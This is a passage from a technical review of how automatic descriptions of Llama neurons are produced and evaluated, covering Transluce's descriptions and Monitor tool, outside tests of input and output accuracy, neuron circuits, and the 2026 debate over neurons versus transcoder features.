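The count of meanings is probably higher than it would be for a typical Llama neuron. Liu and colleagues examined only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which are likely to have more varied exemplars than most. Some of the meanings also overlap. For neuron 12085 in layer 5, they list the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), names of towns with notable institutions, and names of towns anywhere in the world, which look like one meaning at three levels of breadth. Another neuron's description, about combining two video-game items, seems to come from a single exemplar.

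The study therefore supports the idea that one description can hide variety in what a neuron responds to, but it doesn't establish how many meanings a neuron has or show that several descriptions predict its activations better than one. Liu and colleagues give a few examples alongside descriptions from Transluce's method, but they compare scores only between their own system with and without revisions. The scores improved with revisions, which suggests that feedback on a draft is useful. Transluce's pipeline lacks this feedback because it generates all its candidate descriptions without using any scores.

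### Later uses of the explainer and simulator

Li and colleagues used their simulator for SAE features to test an explainer that writes descriptions only from a feature's direction in the residual stream, rather than from exemplars. They insert the direction where the model would normally have the representation of a word. On 1,550 features held out from training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.1 as an explainer of its own features, compared with 43.3 for the reference labels from Neuronpedia, on a scale where perfect correlation is 100.

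This is less impressive than it sounds, because the reference labels are also machine-written and often poor. Li and colleagues inspected 100 cases in which a language model had judged the explainer's description completely unlike the reference. They attributed about 44% of these cases to the reference label and about 27% to a real mistake by the explainer. For example, one feature fires on phrases such as "rather than", and the explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, while the reference label was about computational and algorithmic processes.

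Their results also show that two reasonable automatic measures can rank the same explainers differently, which is another reason not to rely on simulation alone. The instruction-tuned version of Llama wrote descriptions that were among the closest to the reference labels, scoring 77.1 out of 100 for similarity, but it scored only 42.7 in simulation. The ordinary version scored slightly lower for similarity, at 76.2, but higher in simulation, at 45.1.

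*ADAG* also compares human and machine descriptions, this time using Transluce's released models. Arora and colleagues used eight groups of neurons they had picked by hand in an earlier study of how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". They tested how well the descriptions predicted input attributions, meaning how much each token in the prompt contributed to a group's activation. One expert annotator worked from the same exemplars as the explainer, and the machine description was the best of 20 candidates.

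The human descriptions averaged 0.779 and the machine descriptions 0.774, and each scored higher on four groups. With so few groups, all from one narrow task, this shows only that the two were roughly level. The machine descriptions scored lower on all three groups that push the model towards a certain kind of answer. On the group labelled "say Austin", the machine description scored 0.437 and the human one 0.665.

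Arora and colleagues also compared descriptions of what each group does to the model's next word. The machine's descriptions did much better, at 0.812 against 0.648, but Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and scored them, so this result isn't evidence about Transluce's models.

Simulation, as Transluce uses it, can't measure how accurately a description states a neuron's effect on the output. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that fires on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern. The feature makes words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. "Promotes female pronouns" would be an accurate description, but a simulator could not use it to predict where the feature fires. Gur-Arieh and colleagues based descriptions on such effects.

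## Evidence from changing the described neurons

What a neuron does to the output depends partly on weights that have no influence on when it fires. Besides the two lists of weights that determine its activation, each neuron $i$ has a third list, $d_i$, which is a fixed direction in the residual stream. The neuron multiplies $d_i$ by its activation $\phi_i(z)$, so a layer's neurons together add

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \sum_i \phi_i(z)\, d_i$$

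to the residual stream. Exemplars and simulation scores depend only on $\phi_i$. Suppose two neurons always have the same activations but opposite directions $d_i$. They have the same exemplars, and any description gets the same score for both, although one makes a word more likely and the other makes it less likely.

A real example is neuron L28/N2760 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that Transluce's description of this neuron does not mention John.

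Knowing $d_i$ is also not enough to tell how a neuron affects the model's output. Later layers may not use what the neuron writes, or other neurons may write much the same thing, so removing one changes nothing. The direct test is to change the activations and observe the output. Huang and colleagues did this for OpenAI's descriptions, with mostly poor results.

### Monitor and the "9.8 or 9.11" question

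Transluce built its interface, Monitor, for this kind of intervention. Monitor lists the neurons that stand out on a prompt and groups those with similar descriptions. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini shortens each description, and an embedding model converts the shortened text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering algorithm then groups descriptions with similar numbers, and GPT-4o-mini writes a title for each group.

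A user steers the model by typing a phrase such as "Bible verses". Monitor finds the 500 neurons whose descriptions are closest to the phrase, about 0.1% of the model's neurons, and sets their activations to zero while the model runs. Because it always selects 500, it will include loosely related neurons when the concept is narrow and miss some relevant ones when it is broad.

In 2024, chatbots often made the well-known error of answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce studied this error by testing Llama on 1,280 comparisons of decimal numbers while switching off different sets of neurons.

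| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Neurons matching "Bible verses" | 76% |
| Combined set | 79% |

Transluce's table gives 79% for the combined set, while its text gives 77%. Both figures are close to the result for the Bible neurons alone, so the discrepancy hardly matters. Sampling error on 1,280 comparisons is less than three percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the rise from 55% to 76%.

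It is less clear why Bible neurons would affect arithmetic. They may lead the model to treat the numbers as chapter and verse, in which case 9:11 does come after 9:8. Or superposition may cause these neurons to activate on decimals for reasons unrelated to the Bible, and that activity may interfere with the comparison. Switching the neurons off would help in either case, even though their description is informative in the first and misleading in the second.

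The random neurons are also a fairly weak control. Most neurons are nearly inactive on any given prompt, so setting 500 random ones to zero probably changes very little. A stricter control would switch off neurons that are as active on the question as the chosen ones but have unrelated descriptions. Transluce cautioned that the improvement may partly reflect overfitting. Switching off neurons that someone picked while investigating one kind of error will tend to help more with that error than with others.

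The experiment shows that searching the descriptions can find neurons that matter for a behaviour, which Huang and colleagues had rarely managed with OpenAI's descriptions. It also shows why it is risky to infer from a description what a neuron is doing on a particular prompt, since the question had nothing to do with the Bible.

Dasdan and colleagues encountered this limit when they used Transluce's platform to study moral reasoning. They gave Llama 54 moral prompts and counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description matched a fixed set of rules. About 5% of the listed neurons qualified. On variants of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five, the first ethics-related neuron typically ranked third by activation, and ninth on the other prompts.

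Dasdan and colleagues did not check the descriptions on their own prompts or change any neurons. They acknowledge that a high rank does not show that a neuron influenced the verdict. Their counts therefore measure how often certain labels appear, and the neurons with those labels may do something else on a trolley problem.

### An outside test on 2,560 neurons

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested Transluce's descriptions of 80 neurons from each of the model's 32 layers. They compared these with descriptions from a simpler method, in which GPT-4o-mini worked from the same exemplars but did not have its descriptions selected from many candidates, as Transluce's were. They call the simpler method MaxAct and Transluce's method MaxAct++.

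They also tried two methods that describe a neuron by its effects. VocabProj multiplies the neuron's output direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into scores for each possible next token:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

The largest entries of $w$ correspond to the tokens the neuron most directly promotes, and the smallest to those it suppresses. An explainer writes a description from both lists. TokenChange instead fixes the neuron at a high activation on 32 short random texts, records which tokens' scores change most, and gives those tokens to the explainer. Neither method needs a search through billions of tokens for exemplars.

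Each description then faced two tests:

- **Inputs.** Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced higher activations on average, taking the highest activation in each sentence.
- **Outputs.** Llama continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the team held the neuron at several fixed values. They did the same for two random neurons. GPT-4o-mini read the description and the three sets of texts, and had to pick the set that came from the described neuron.

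The table shows the percentage of neurons that passed. A description with no information would pass the input test about half the time and the output test a third of the time.

| Description based on | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars, simple method (MaxAct) | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Exemplars, Transluce's method (MaxAct++) | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| Output direction (VocabProj) | 71.2 | 45.8 |
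| Effect of raising the activation (TokenChange) | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| Exemplars and both output methods, joined together | 84.9 | 44.6 |

Transluce's descriptions did best on the input test. This is useful independent evidence, because neither the sentences nor the pass mark depended on Transluce's simulator. If the simulator had given high scores to wording that only it could use, Gemini would have had difficulty writing sentences from it. But the test is lenient, because one strongly activating word in a sentence is enough.

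On outputs, Transluce's descriptions scored less than six points above chance, and their lead over the simple method was within the margin of error of about two points on each score. Choosing among many candidates therefore made the descriptions more accurate about inputs without clearly making them more accurate about effects, which is unsurprising because the pipeline selects only for accuracy about inputs. VocabProj scored more than 12 points above chance, although it needs only one matrix multiplication per neuron.

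Even VocabProj failed on more than half of the neurons, so wrong descriptions explain only some of the failures. A single neuron's effect may be too small for a judge to recognise in a short text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features are harder to steer because MLP layers change the residual stream gradually. For SAE features of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B, simple exemplar descriptions passed the output test 71.8% of the time. The team called the output test fairly noisy and did not distinguish between concepts that a feature promotes and those it suppresses.

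They compared exemplar and output descriptions for 100 SAE features of Google's Gemma-2, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two descriptions were similar, and in 13% they had no clear relation. In the rest, one was a more general version of the other or the two described different parts of what the feature did. One such feature fires on competitive business text and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A user steering with this feature would want to know that it promotes words about war.

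### Following one answer through the neurons

Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised the activation of one neuron at a time on unrelated prompts. Arora and colleagues, in their work on neuron circuits, started from a particular answer and looked for the neurons that had contributed to it. A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for its behaviour on a task. Researchers had mostly built circuits from SAE features and similar units because they assumed neuron circuits would be too large to be useful.

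The team first tested this assumption on subject-verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They replaced every unit outside the circuit with its average activation and measured how much of the preference survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit replaced by its average. If $m$ were 4 for $M$, 3.6 for $C$ and 0 for $\varnothing$, faithfulness would be 0.9. A second measure, completeness, repeats the calculation with the circuit removed and everything else intact, so a value near zero means the circuit contains nearly everything the model needs.

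About 200 neurons were enough to reach near-perfect values on both measures, so neuron circuits were about as small as circuits built from SAE features of the MLP's output. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, where the contributions of all the neurons are added together. Using individual neuron activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. The team reduced their size further by replacing the usual method of estimating each unit's importance with RelP, which calculates it from a linear approximation of the model in a single backward pass. The main test covers only four types of template sentence, and it measures how many neurons are needed, not whether anyone can describe them.

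A second experiment used the descriptions with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. For this question, RelP selected 257 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Arora and colleagues read Transluce's descriptions of these neurons, chose 23 neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

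Transluce then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant. For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name another state's capital. Changing the "state" group did not change the top answer. Its six neurons may have been redundant, or may have shifted the probabilities too little to change the top answer. Or their descriptions may fit the inputs that activate them but explain little about their role in this answer.

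One neuron in the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079−, had a large effect by itself. Transluce describes it as firing on "is" in statements about state capitals. The team varied its strength from zero to twice the normal value on 50 similar questions. In most of them, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL that changed behaviour as its description predicted.

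This case supports using descriptions to interpret neurons that another method has already found to be important, which is easier than finding them by description alone. RelP had already reduced 458,752 neurons to 257 that mattered for the answer, and people chose fewer than a tenth of those. The team also chose a multiplier for each group from a range of −4 to 4, which left some room to find a setting that produced the expected answer. Some of the neurons would have been hard to find by searching their descriptions. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un", so a user searching Monitor for "Austin" would probably have missed it. Another, in the "Dallas" group, responds mainly to Houston.

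### Neurons and learned features in late 2026

By late 2026, several groups were arguing that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined transcoders, which are related to SAEs but learn to imitate an entire MLP layer instead of reconstructing the model's state at one point. If neurons were the wrong units, a transcoder should find different units.

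In practice, many transcoder features were copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of one neuron, counting the positive and negative sides separately, as Transluce had. They looked for such features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features were a minority of the features but accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were much rarer in early layers.

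The copies were also the most reproducible features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. In most configurations, most of the features that appeared in both transcoders were neuron features. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, compared with the layer's 20,480 neuron sides.

Transcoders still had advantages. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several meanings, and the transcoder combined neurons into features more specific to the colour. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations but clearly less so across their whole range. This supports Transluce's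 choice to describe neurons, but it also confirms that descriptions written from top exemplars cover the most easily described part of a neuron's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski used only automatic measures of interpretability and did not test chat models.

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had co-written OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 neurons, made a more sweeping claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron sides have one main function.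 The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues kept only the most active neurons for each token in a Qwen model. The model sends each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks. With about 8% of the neurons in those sub-networks left on, its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. Using fewer neurons leaves fewer descriptions to read when explaining an output.

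inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that this figure came from a single model, and measured 23 others with the same permitted rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But they have many more neurons, so the number needed for each token was about 20 times higher in the largest Gemma 3 model than in the smallest. Each neuron might have a clear meaning and an explanation could still be too long for a person to read. Another reply, by testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, accepts much of Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures.

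Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, approached the same dispute by examining what neurons add to the residual stream. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving neuron outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the mixed exemplars that led researchers to call neurons polysemantic. The "John" neuron, for example, fires in two unrelated contexts but makes the same contribution in both, so its output is easier to describe than its inputs. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

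A companion study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), is closer to what Transluce had hoped to do with Monitor. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons for safety tasks, using the neurons' strongest exemplars, their automatic descriptions and the words they promote. Steering open-weight models with the chosen neurons worked about as well as methods that require training. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because the selection combined descriptions with information about outputs, these results do not show how well the descriptions would have worked alone.
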